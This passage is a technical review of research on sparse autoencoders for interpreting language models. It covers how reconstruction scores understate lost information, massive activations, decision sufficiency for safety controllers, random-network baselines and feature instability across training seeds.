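The circle lies in a flat plane, so an SAE can reconstruct it accurately from a few features and loses mainly the circle's meaning. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) proves that a low reconstruction error is enough to capture the space containing such a shape, provided that the features overlap very little. With k features, the overlap between any two must be below 1/(2k − 1), which is 0.33 for two features and 0.01 for fifty. In practice, SAEs seem to use more features than necessary. Shi and colleagues cite tests on Llama 3.1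 8B in which five SAE designs needed far more features to cover curved structures than the number of dimensions those structures occupy.

Activations may also contain a dense component, spread over so many directions that no short list describes it. Gao and colleagues investigated this by training SAEs on random noise. Judging by the exponents that Shi and colleagues report, doubling the dictionary size reduced the error by about 3% on noise and about 16% on GPT-2's activations. If real activations contain something like noise, larger dictionaries will reduce the resulting error very slowly. However, nobody has identified such a component in a real model.

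### Splitting the error in two

To find out which kinds of loss matter in real models, Engels and colleagues studied the error itself. They collected about 247,000 activations from each of several layers of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, ran them through public SAEs and calculated the error, x − x̂, for each. They then fitted a linear regression that predicts the error from the original activation:

x − x̂ = Bx + remainder

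The matrix B is the same for every input. The part of the error it predicts, Bx, is the linear error, and the rest is the nonlinear error. B was fitted on 150,000 activations and tested on the others.

A concept missing from the dictionary would produce linear error. If the driving SAE always omits the third number, its error is (0, 0, x₃), which a linear regression predicts perfectly. Uniform shrinkage also produces linear error, since an SAE that returns 90% of every activation x has an error of 0.1x. But if the SAE drops the third number only when the other two are larger, the error depends on a comparison, and no single matrix can predict it for every input.

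The regression explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, and the share was lower for SAEs with more features or a higher L0. A second regression, which predicted the size of the error (its squared length), explained 70% to 95% of the variance. Larger SAEs also tended to fail on the same words as smaller ones.

At the middle layers, the linear error shrank as the dictionary grew, while the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant for a given L0. The two errors were about equal for one SAE with 16,384 features at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. If its total FVU was 0.31, as the fitted curve suggests, each error was about 0.155. With a million features, the total would be 0.22. If the nonlinear error stayed at 0.155, it would then make up about 70% of the total. But in some other layers, the nonlinear error also fell somewhat as dictionaries grew.

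Engels and colleagues think the nonlinear error contains fewer concepts that a larger SAE could still learn than the linear error does. To test this, they trained new SAEs on each part. These left 59% of the variance unexplained in the nonlinear part and 54% in the linear part, and features from the nonlinear part were about five percentage points less interpretable. This supports their view, but the differences are small. Shi and colleagues caution that the linear part, though predictable, doesn't have to consist of concepts that people would recognise, and that the nonlinear part may still contain some.

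Researchers tested two ways of reducing the nonlinear error. The first replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, which searches for a good code for each input. This lowered the total fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged, perhaps because the search fixed only easy errors such as shrinkage. The second used the outputs of SAEs from earlier parts of the network, which predicted 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error and 6% to 10% of the total. These predictions could help researchers trace what the error contains, but they leave most of it unexplained.

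### What the remedies recover

Training an SAE on a single subject is one way to make better use of its limited number of features. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby trained SAEs for Gemma 2 on about 195,000 medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained 15% to 20% more of the variance than Gemma Scope's did at similar sparsity. Their features included "infectious mononucleosis" and "taste sensations", while the Gemma Scope features listed for comparison included the word "often" and forms of "get". Labels for both sets of features predicted the features' activity well, with scores above 0.9 out of 1, so the improvement is in the features' subject matter.

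The medical SAEs left less linear error, as one would expect if they had learned concepts missing from a general dictionary. The paper describes the remaining error as smaller but more purely nonlinear. An SAE that uses its features for medicine has fewer for anything else, so it would be a poor choice for finding unexpected misbehaviour.

A better encoder can reduce another part of the error. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt trained SAEs on GPT-2 with either the usual encoder or one with an extra layer. The extra layer lowered the normalised error from 0.061 to 0.055 with slightly fewer active features, and raised the median score of the labels from about 0.6 to 0.83. But 22% of the features in that SAE never became active, compared with 11% with the usual encoder. A third method, which searched for a code for each input, had a higher error than both, 0.070, although the researchers hadn't tuned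 it for this scale.

*Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (Yin and Townsend, 2026) describes a change that takes less compute. It replaces ReLU or its equivalent with an adjustable function that adds only 20 numbers to the SAE and takes 4 to 25 minutes to train. This improved reconstruction at the same sparsity in all three models tested, but the encoder still works in one pass.

A better encoder can't make up for a poor dictionary. Barin-Pacela and colleagues built artificial activations and tested SAEs on combinations of concepts that hadn't occurred together in training. Searching for the best code with the true dictionary recovered the concepts almost perfectly. The same search with the SAE's learned dictionary did not recover them as well, because many of the learned directions were badly wrong. This fits the small gain from gradient pursuit on Gemma. A search also takes much more compute than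 a single pass through the encoder. In *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, Sun and colleagues (2026) try to reduce that compute by grouping related features.

Cui and colleagues instead change the training objective. Their reweighted SAE multiplies the error in each entry of the activation by a weight, which is larger for entries that seem to represent a single concept. They can't directly observe whether an entry does, so they use variance as a stand-in. Across the 12 layers of Pythia-160M, a small language model, reweighting raised the accuracy with which labels predicted feature activity by an average of 3.8 percentage points, with gains of 0.8 to 6.9 points in individual layers. Milder weights raised it by 1.4 points on average.

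Reweighting doesn't change the encoder or the size of the dictionary, and it could make some omissions worse. In the artificial tests, each weight equalled the variance of its entry. Suppose the first two numbers in the driving example each have a variance of 50, while the number that controls the brakes has a variance of 0.25. Training squares the weighted errors, so an error in the braking number would count 1/40,000 as much as an equal error in either of the first two.

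Some errors would remain even with a perfect encoder and unlimited data, because the training objective can favour the wrong features. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* shows that the objective can reward merging two concepts into one feature or splitting one concept into several. Shi and colleagues describe an extreme case where the data contained only two true features, yet a random dictionary of 1,000 features achieved a better combination of error and sparsity than the best two-feature dictionary.

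*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen et al., 2026) presents the first SAE training algorithm with a mathematical guarantee of recovering the true features. A practical variant outperformed standard methods on language models with up to 2 billion parameters. The guarantee depends on assumptions about how concepts combine to form activations. Researchers can build those assumptions into artificial data, but they don't yet know the true concepts in a language model well enough to check whether the assumptions hold there.

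## How reconstruction scores understate the loss

Nobody has a list of the true concepts in a language model, so researchers can't count how many an SAE has missed. They usually judge an SAE by two scores for how well it reconstructs activations. The first is variance explained, which is 1 minus the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), so an FVU of 0.05 means the SAE explains 95% of the variance. The second is how much worse the model's predictions get when the reconstructed activation replaces the original. An SAE can do very well on both scores and still miss many concepts.

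### Variance explained and loss recovered

Variance explained takes little compute because it requires only the activations and their reconstructions. But *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that it doesn't account for how reconstruction errors affect the model's predictions.

Researchers score a reconstruction by how much the model's cross-entropy loss rises when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. This loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A rise of 0.1 means that the correct token typically gets about 10% less probability than before, since e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.90.

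It is hard to say whether a rise of 0.1 is good or bad, so many papers convert it into a percentage:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) ÷ (L_zero − L_model)

Here L_model is the normal loss, L_SAE is the loss with the rebuilt activation, and L_zero is the loss when zeros replace the activation. According to *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), an SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0% on this scale and a perfect one scores 100%.

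The score's weakness is its baseline, L_zero. Researchers often apply SAEs to the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Replacing it with zeros erases everything the earlier layers computed, so the model's predictions become terrible and L_zero is very high. Gao and colleagues object that even a very poor reconstruction can get a high score against this baseline.

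Figures from Delisle and Tan show how large the effect can be. They put SAEs into several models from the Pythia family. Pythia-6.9B had a loss of 2.967 on its own and 3.205 with the SAE. The much smaller Pythia-1.4B, with no SAE, had a loss of 3.190 on the same text. So the SAE made the larger model predict slightly worse than a model about a fifth of its size. Suppose that zeros would raise the loss to 10, which is a little better than guessing at random among 50,000 tokens. The loss recovered would be

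(10 − 3.205) ÷ (10 − 2.967) = 96.6%

If the baseline were the smaller model instead of zeros, the score would be slightly below 0%.

Gao and colleagues had the same problem in 2024 with their 16-million-feature SAE for GPT-4, which recovered 98.2% of the loss by the usual formula. They preferred to estimate how much compute it would take to train a model from scratch to the same loss as GPT-4 with the SAE inserted, which was 10% of what GPT-4 had needed. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a small rise in loss corresponds to a large cut in compute, and the 10% figure doesn't mean that the SAE preserved 10% of GPT-4's abilities. But an explanation built from those features describes something that predicts text like a considerably weaker model. If GPT-4 can do things that the weaker model can't, the explanation may not cover them.

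The zero baseline is still common. *SAEBench* (2025), the standard collection of tests for SAEs, includes it, and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses it as its main check on behaviour.

Changing the baseline doesn't solve every problem with the loss, because the loss depends only on the probability of the correct token. Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 50%, one wrong token 40% and another 10%. If using the SAE's reconstruction swaps the probabilities of the two wrong tokens, the loss stays the same, although the model's most likely mistake has changed. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares all the probabilities before and after the change. It is zero when they are identical and about 0.42 in this example.

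### Are the errors worse than random ones?

Variance explained treats all errors of the same size as equally bad. Wes Gurnee tested this assumption in 2024 with SAEs for GPT-2. He replaced the model's activations with either the SAE's reconstruction or a random point at the same distance from the original. The reconstruction changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random point did, measured by KL divergence. Shrinkage did not explain the gap. For SAEs that reconstructed only the output of an attention layer, the ratio was 0.9 to 1.7.

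This result puzzled researchers because it suggested that SAEs made systematic errors exactly where they did the most harm. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) repeated the test and got the same result, but argued that the comparison was unfair. Real activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A random direction mostly doesn't reflect these differences, so the later layers may barely react to a change along it.

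They therefore moved each activation along the difference between two other real activations, by the same distance as before. These changes generally did about as much damage as the SAE's errors, though this varied considerably from layer to layer. At layer 6, the two did nearly equal damage for SAEs with a wide range of L0 values.

SAE errors are probably not unusually harmful for their size. This is only mildly reassuring, because a good summary should leave out what matters least, and these SAEs seem to omit parts of the activation that matter about as much as any other. Engels and colleagues found similar evidence when they added either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error back to the SAE's reconstruction. Each part reduced the loss roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part may have helped slightly more.

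### When one direction dominates the variance

The size of the error can be misleading if the activations vary enormously in one direction. In many language models, a few entries of the activation take huge values at a few tokens, often at the start of the text. These massive activations give the model a token to attend to when nothing else is relevant. They can be nearly the same whatever the text is about.

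In the middle layers of some models, massive activations put almost all the variance along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1). Delisle and Tan call the variance in all the other directions "content", and in their November 2026 paper they work out how much of it the usual score hides.

Let V be the total variance and w the share of it along PC1. The error x − x̂ has a part along PC1 and a part perpendicular to it, and by Pythagoras's theorem their squared lengths add up to the squared length of the whole. If the average squared lengths of the two parts are E₁ and E₂, then

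FVU_PC1 = E₁ ÷ wV

FVU_content = E₂ ÷ (1 − w)V

The total FVU is (E₁ + E₂) ÷ V. Substituting for E₁ and E₂ gives

FVU_total = w·FVU_PC1 + (1 − w)·FVU_content

The SAEs copied PC1 almost perfectly, and it contributed less than 0.3% of the total error. Without that term, the equation becomes

FVU_content ≈ FVU_total ÷ (1 − w)

In Qwen-2.5-7B, the first principal component (PC1) accounts for 99.888% of the variance, which leaves 0.112% for everything else. The SAEs explained 99.963% of the total variance, so their fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was 0.037%. Dividing 0.037% by 0.112% gives 0.33, so the SAEs missed a third of the content outside PC1. The total FVU understates that error by a factor of about 890.

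The table gives the figures for nine models. Each SAE had 64 active features and four times as many features in total as the activation has entries.

| Model | Variance along PC1 | Variance explained | Content missed | Understated by a factor of | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 33.0% | 890 | 0.115 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.6% | 14.1% | 32 | 0.081 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.2% | 25.5% | 31 | 0.089 |
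| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 99.1% | 22.7% | 26 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 98.7% | 28.4% | 22 | 0.238 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 99.0% | 14.9% | 14 | 0.159 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 98.0% | 11.3% | 5.5 | 0.176 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 95.3% | 20.8% | 4.5 | 0.089 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.3% | 21.7% | 3.3 | 0.080 |

The Qwen SAEs score best of the nine on variance explained and the Gemma-2-9B SAEs score worst, but the Qwen SAEs also miss the most content. Ranking the SAEs by the rise in loss gives a third order. The Pythia-6.9B SAE missed less content than the Qwen one but raised the loss twice as much. An SAE that misses a third of the content variance therefore doesn't necessarily miss a third of what the model uses. The corrected score fixes a misleading denominator, but it still measures only how well an SAE copies the activations.

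### Important features that do not recur

Massive activations also distort the usual ranking of a model's features by importance, which measures how much the loss rises when each feature is ablated from the rebuilt activation. Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations from different random starting points. They counted a feature as recurring if another SAE had a feature with nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). On average, 47 of the 50 most important features did not recur, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. In five of the models, including GPT-2, the average for the most important features was between 43.5 and 48.

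The cause is the cancellation described earlier. An SAE rebuilds one direction from several features that each point partly sideways from it, and their sideways parts cancel. Each SAE has a different set of these features, and removing one leaves the sideways parts of the others uncancelled. To confirm this, Delisle and Tan removed only the sideways part of each top feature and left the copy of PC1 intact. In four models, that alone caused 88% to 100% of the damage. These features rank high mainly because the SAE's copy becomes inaccurate without them, so a high rank doesn't show that a feature is important to the model.

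The penalty on total feature strength largely prevents the problem, but newer SAE designs dropped it because it causes shrinkage. Leaning features need more total strength to reconstruct PC1, so the penalty discourages them. In GPT-2, adding a modest penalty raised the share of recurring features among the top 50 from 6% to 95%, while sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%.

Delisle and Tan's main fix is to subtract the PC1 part from each activation, train the SAE on the rest, and add the PC1 part back before the reconstructed activation goes into the model. In the six affected models in the table (Qwen, GPT-2, Llama and the three larger Pythia models), this raised the share of top-50 features that recur from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. People who already have a trained SAE can get a similar benefit by excluding features that align with PC1 from the ranking, which removes only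 1% to 4% of the features.

The fix improves the ranking much more than the reconstruction, and the SAEs still miss most of the content they missed before. In Qwen, the missing content fell from 33% to 22% and the rise in loss fell by 44%, but in the other models the missing content fell by only 1% to 5% of its previous value.

A better ranking does help when researchers use it to change a model's behaviour. In one test, Delisle and Tan tried to make models switch between "is" and "are". They chose five features from the top 50 and copied their values from a sentence with a plural subject into one with a singular subject, or the reverse. With the usual ranking, this never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen, but leaving out PC1-aligned features raised the success rate to 9%, 32% and 4% respectively. In Pythia-160M, it never worked with either ranking.

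The problem is small in the two Gemma models, where 87% and 92% of the top 50 features recurred without any fix. In Gemma-2-2B, the "is/are" test succeeded about 65% of the time with either ranking. The problem also depends on the layer. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, PC1 explains only 11% of the variance, and 96% of the top features recurred.

Many SAEs that people download are also largely unaffected. For Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, the content FVU is typically 1.02 to 1.05 times the total FVU. For Gemma Scope 2 it is about twice the total, and for Qwen Scope about 99 times. The Qwen Scope ratio falls to about 1.03 without the 0.8% of activations that are extremely large, which its developers also excluded from training. OpenAI's SAEs avoid the problem by rescaling every activation to the same length. The same GPT-2 SAE has a ratio of 1.03 on the rescaled activations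 and 10.9 on the original ones, so readers need to know which activations a score was computed on.

### Equal scores, different information

Even without a dominant direction, two SAEs with the same score can lose different information. Suppose an activation has two numbers with equal variance, one for whether a pedestrian is ahead and one for whether it is raining. One SAE reconstructs only the first number and another reconstructs only the second. Both have an FVU of 0.5 and one active feature, but a probe for pedestrians would work only on the first SAE's reconstruction.

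Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that reconstruction scores can understate the loss at any setting of the probe's regularisation, and tried to train SAEs that lose less of what probes can read. The method fits one set of linear probes to the original activations and another to the rebuilt ones, and penalises the SAE when their predictions differ. On GPT-2, this cut the average difference by 10.6% to 11.4% without increasing reconstruction error. About two thirds of randomly chosen probe targets clearly benefited, but some got worse.

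The new SAEs preserved the model's predictions on natural text about as well as ordinary ones. But they did worse on a standard test in which the model has to pick the right name to finish a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". An average over natural text can easily miss a loss like this, because few sentences depend on that skill.

### When two situations get the same code

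If a system has to act on an SAE's output, that output must contain enough information to choose the right action. In the driving example, the activations (3, 4, 1) and (3, 4, 0) both give the feature values 3 and 4, because the SAE keeps only two features. The car should brake in one case and not in the other. A controller that reads only those feature values must treat the two cases alike, so it can't be right in both, no matter how well it is designed or how much data it is trained on.

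Li and Shen (2026) turn this into a test in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*. Their controller decides whether a language model should assist with a request, ask for clarification or refuse. The controller's input is decision-sufficient if the best controller using only that input does as well, on average, as the best controller with full information about the situation. The information gap is the difference in average performance between the two.

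One of their examples has two requests that come under the same written policy and produce the same values for two selected SAE features, both of which are off. People rated the model's responses on a scale where 0 is best and 1 is worst:

| Request | Ask | Refuse | Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write an acknowledgment, arrange an accessible meeting and make a referral | 0.350 | 0.525 | 0.000 |
| Fabricate supporting documents | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.800 |

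If a controller can tell the requests apart, it assists with the first and refuses the second, for an average loss of (0 + 0.1)/2 = 0.05. If it can't, it does best by refusing both, for an average loss of (0.525 + 0.1)/2 = 0.3125. The information gap is the difference between these losses, 0.2625. Refusing both is cautious but denies someone legitimate help.

Li and Shen picked this pair as an illustration after seeing the data. Over all 96 situations in their main test, which used the small model SmolLM2, the gap was 0.117 for one SAE and 0.108 for another, even though the controller could also read the policy. On an earlier set of 80 situations, the gap was about 0.035.

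Comparing situations in pairs can miss a gap. For example, three situations might have the same code, with asking or assisting acceptable in the first, asking or refusing in the second, and assisting or refusing in the third. Any two of them share an acceptable action, but no action is acceptable in all three. Li and Shen constructed such a case, but the one candidate they found in natural language did not hold up when they rechecked it.

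The method also separates the loss caused by missing information from the loss caused by a badly designed controller. In a test on Qwen2.5 with 16 features, the lowest possible loss was 0.338 with full information and 0.398 with the features alone. Restricting the controller to a simple type of rule raised this minimum to 0.444, and the trained rule had a loss of 0.466. Better training could remove at most the last 0.022. Removing the 0.060 gap between full information and the features alone would require changing the controller's inputs.

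These results cover only a few selected features, each recorded as on or off, not the SAE's full output. The information may have been missing from the model's activation, or it may have been lost when the SAE encoded the activation, when Li and Shen selected the features, or when they reduced the values to on and off. Two on/off features can distinguish four cases, which would be enough for three actions if they were the right features. With up to 64 features, many of the gaps disappeared. But that many features can give nearly every situation in a small test its own code, and a controller could then memorise the right action for each, so a gap of zero in the test doesn't guarantee a gap of zero in new situations.

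### Training an SAE on actions

If copying an activation doesn't guarantee that the SAE keeps what matters for behaviour, an obvious remedy is to include behaviour in the training objective. Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for a small network that plays the Game of Hidden Rules. The player sorts coloured shapes into four buckets and learns only whether each move is accepted. In each game, one of two hidden rules determines which shape belongs in which bucket. Their SAE minimises

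‖x − x̂‖² + β‖z‖₁ + α‖G(z) − ℓ‖²

The first two terms are the usual error and penalty. In the last term, ℓ is the list of the network's scores for its possible actions, G is a linear function that estimates those scores from the SAE's features z, and α is 0.1. If the driving SAE had a term like this, dropping the number that controls the brakes would increase its loss much more, because G could no longer predict when the car brakes.

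The resulting features matched the choices in the game fairly well. Tan and colleagues selected features that, when active, correctly identified the network's chosen bucket at least 80% of the time. Together, these features covered every bucket choice in 10,000 held-out samples; for shapes, coverage was 78.5%. Each group was less precise than its members because their false alarms add up. When at least one feature in a bucket's group was active, the network had chosen that bucket only 51% of the time.

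Tan and colleagues trained no SAE without the action term for comparison, so its contribution is unclear. The term also requires only that a new linear function can predict the actions from the features, so the network's own later layers might still produce a different action if given the rebuilt activation.

End-to-end SAEs are trained directly on the model's output after their reconstructions replace its activations. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) compared them with ordinary SAEs that raised the model's loss by a similar amount. The end-to-end SAEs needed fewer active features but were significantly worse at reproducing the direction of the activation. An SAE can therefore preserve the model's output well while reconstructing its activations poorly. Preserving the output also doesn't ensure that the features are the ones the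 model uses. Lee and Heimersheim expected end-to-end features to influence GPT-2's output more strongly than ordinary SAE features, but found that they did not.

### Better copies with worse features

Researchers usually compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, the average number of active features. They consider the SAE with the lowest error at a given L0 the best. This assumes L0 is a matter of taste, with a lower value giving a simpler but rougher description.

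The earlier example of sirens and flashing lights shows why that can be wrong. Suppose both are present in 80% of cases, only a siren in 10%, and only lights in 10%. Each has a strength of 1, and the SAE can use only one feature at a time. An SAE with the two correct features has to leave out either the siren or the lights whenever both are present, so its average squared error is 0.8. An SAE with a single feature halfway between them reconstructs the pair perfectly and has an error of 0.5 when only one is present, for an average of 0.1. The SAE with the wrong feature therefore has one eighth of the error. If the SAE could use two features at a time, the correct features would have no error.

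*Sparse but Wrong* found the same thing on a larger scale, using artificial activations made from 50 perpendicular concepts, with about 11 present at a time. When only one feature could be active, a trained SAE reconstructed the activations much better than an SAE built with the 50 true directions, but the trained SAE's features bore almost no relation to the concepts. When 11 features could be active, training found all 50 concepts. The paper concludes that there is no real trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and that L0 has a correct value and many incorrect ones.

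That conclusion is convincing for the artificial data, but harder to apply to a language model. Nobody knows how many concepts a real activation contains, and the number probably changes from token to token. Tests on real models also give different best values. Gao and colleagues found that allowing more active features made the features harder to describe as simple patterns of tokens, but better at matching known concepts, until so many were active that the code was no longer sparse.

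Keeping a fixed number of active features can also make an explanation less stable. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) describes how a feature can disappear when somebody rephrases a sentence. If an SAE keeps the 32 strongest features, a feature that ranks 32nd on the original sentence may rank 33rd on the paraphrase and drop to zero, even if the evidence for it is just as strong. A reader would wrongly conclude that the concept was absent.

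*SAEBench* treats a good balance of sparsity and reconstruction as necessary but not sufficient, and adds other tests, such as how well a few features can identify a known concept. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked six of these tests and found that two could give an SAE worse scores the longer it trained. Chanin also trained SAEs of four similar designs, each from three random starting points. Only seven of 34 measures could tell the designs apart with any confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

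Reconstruction scores remain popular partly because they are precise and repeatable, while the alternatives are often noisy. But a repeatable score can still rank the wrong SAE higher, as in the siren example, where the halfway feature would always score better.

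## Whether the features belong to the model

An SAE can score well and have accurately labeled features without describing how the model works. Suppose an SAE trained on a driving network's activations has a feature that is active whenever it rains. The network may slow down because of the rain. Or it may ignore the rain, in which case the SAE has a rain feature only because rain changes the camera image and therefore the activations. The feature may also be an accident of the SAE's training, in which case a second SAE trained on the same activations wouldn't have it.

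Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, have argued that any method based only on activations risks picking up patterns in the inputs. They distinguish features of the activations, which describe their statistical structure, from features of the model, which the model uses in its computation. An SAE is trained to reconstruct activations, regardless of what later layers do with them. If rain causes much of the variation in the activations, learning a rain feature can help the SAE reconstruct them, whether or not the network responds to rain. This argument shows that the problem can occur, but not how common it is.

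### Networks that have learned nothing

One way to test whether features belong to the model is to apply the same method to a network with random weights. Features found in such a network can't reflect anything it learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites a study by Heap and colleagues in which SAEs applied to networks with random weights still found features that looked interpretable.

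A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can find features with readable labels even in a transformer with random weights, because the network still receives real text and passes on much of the information in it. The word "Texas" enters the network as the same list of numbers every time, so the activations it produces tend to be similar, and an SAE can learn a feature for them. The label "the word Texas" would be accurate, but it would describe the text rather than anything the network had learned to do. A trained network may well have other kinds of features too, but a readable label is not evidence of them.

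The paper's title refers to a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond, because the researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% significance level, 10,000 tests on pure noise produce about 500 false positives.

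Corrections for multiple tests solve the salmon's problem, but not the problem with random networks, where a result can be far better than chance and still have nothing to do with training. The paper therefore proposes comparing each result with the results from randomised networks:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) ÷ (B + 1)

Here B is the number of random networks. If B is 100 and a probe on the trained network beats the probes on all the random ones, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. This test randomises the network, unlike the control tasks described earlier, which randomise the labels.

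The paper applied the test to three probing tasks. In the first, probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews from BERT's activations. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 random versions of BERT. In the second task, which used parts of speech, only the middle layers passed the test. In the third, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a small Pythia model's activations on their names. Probes on the model's input vectors for the names already explained about 45% of the variance. Random layers lowered this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the final layers, the difference between trained and random was clear.

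BERT may still use sentiment despite these results. A probe can find words like "awful" in film reviews even after the text passes through random layers, and a trained model may use those words too. The test measures how much more easily a probe can read a concept after training, and the result depends on what the researcher randomises. In the geography task, the input vectors kept their trained values, so the comparison covered only the layers above them.

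The paper does not apply the test to SAEs. Doing so would require training a new SAE on each of at least 20 random networks to get p below 0.05. The paper also calls the test a low bar, because several incompatible explanations of a trained network can pass it.

### Random directions in place of learned ones

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE instead. If the usual tests measure how well an SAE has learned the model's features, an SAE that couldn't learn them should do much worse. The paper also ran the tests on 3,200 known directions.

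The paper describes three deliberately restricted SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, each with 73,728 features. The first had random feature directions that stayed fixed while the encoder learned when to activate them. The second had a fixed random encoder, so only the feature directions and activation thresholds could adapt. The third started with random directions, and training could rotate each one by at most about 37 degrees (a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction).

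One test was causal editing. In the paper's example, the researchers take the model's activation on "Paris", swap in some feature values from "Tokyo", and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score is the average of success at the intended change and success at leaving other facts alone. The table gives this score for one SAE design and the variance explained for another, both with about 160 active features.

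| Random part | Variance explained | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|
| None (fully trained) | 85% | 0.72 |
| Directions, able to move up to 37 degrees | 79% | 0.73 |
| Directions, fixed | 58% | 0.57–0.62 |
| Encoder, fixed | 60% | 0.63 |

The paper reports that its baselines match fully trained SAEs, with label scores of 0.87 against 0.90 and similar results on other tests. This holds mainly for the baseline SAE whose directions could move during training, which was not very random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in a space this large typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Training could therefore change each feature a great deal within its permitted range, and it could change the encoder without restriction.

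The SAEs with fixed random parts did clearly worse at reconstruction than the fully trained ones. Their causal editing scores also overstate how well they did, because an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5 by leaving all other facts alone, even though it never made the intended change. Above that baseline, the fully trained SAE gained 0.22 and the one with fixed random directions gained 0.07 to 0.12.

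The most damaging result for the usual tests comes from sparse probing, which checks whether a single feature can identify a known concept such as a profession or a language. At one setting, the SAE with fixed random directions scored 0.70, the same as the fully trained one. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance. About 30% of the features with a fixed random encoder also had label scores above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5. The paper presents these results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves, which seems right.

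### Training again with another seed

Neither kind of random baseline tests whether the features depend on the SAE's own training. Researchers test this by comparing SAEs trained from different random starting points, or seeds, as Delisle and Tan did. Paulo and Belrose compared two such SAEs for Llama-3-8B and found that only about 30% of the features appeared in both.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compared the features of 96 SAEs for one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. Like Delisle and Tan, they counted two features as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Most features reappeared either in nearly every SAE or in almost none.

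Differences in the models, the SAEs and the criteria probably all contribute to the gap between 30% and 75%. Paulo and Belrose compared encoders as well as directions, whereas Gerasimov and colleagues compared only directions.

Gerasimov and colleagues then compared the stable features, which reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, with the unstable ones, which reappeared in at most 5%. Unstable features were active less than half as often, so the researchers removed four of them for every stable one. Removing the unstable features still did much less harm to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing the stable ones. This average can hide exceptions. For example, massive activations make some features both unstable and very damaging to remove.

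The labels of stable and unstable features also differed. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy from their labels alone. A feature described as a fragment of a word is therefore more likely to be missing from another SAE.

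An unstable feature may still reflect something real. Suppose one SAE has features along the three axes of a three-dimensional space, and another has features along these directions:

(2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3

The second SAE's features are also perpendicular to each other and span the same space as the first's. But the highest similarity between a feature in one SAE and a feature in the other is 2/3, so by the 0.7 criterion the two SAEs share no features. If the model uses the space as a whole, both sets of features are valid descriptions of it, and neither is more real than the other.

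Gerasimov and colleagues think this explains much of the instability. The space spanned by the unstable features in one SAE also captured the unstable features of other SAEs well, and a classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one SAE worked almost equally well on another. But by their measure, the space has an effective dimension of about 60% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable features. A reader who knows that something real is spread over 450 or more dimensions still can't tell from that what any single feature means.

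The amount of training data also affects which features appear. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million. Training the SAEs on less data only slightly worsened the model's predictions from the rebuilt activations. But for one SAE design, only 2% of features at 5 million tokens closely matched a feature in the 500-million-token SAE, and 29% did at 50 million. For another design, the share rose from 28% to 47% over the same range.

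Some of the weaker matches are misleading. Ghosh and colleagues report, for example, that the closest counterpart of a feature for the word "average" was a feature for mathematical formatting. The percentages are also hard to judge without an estimate of the highest achievable overlap. If two SAEs trained on the full 500 million tokens with different seeds shared only 30% of their features, 29% would be close to the most anyone could expect.

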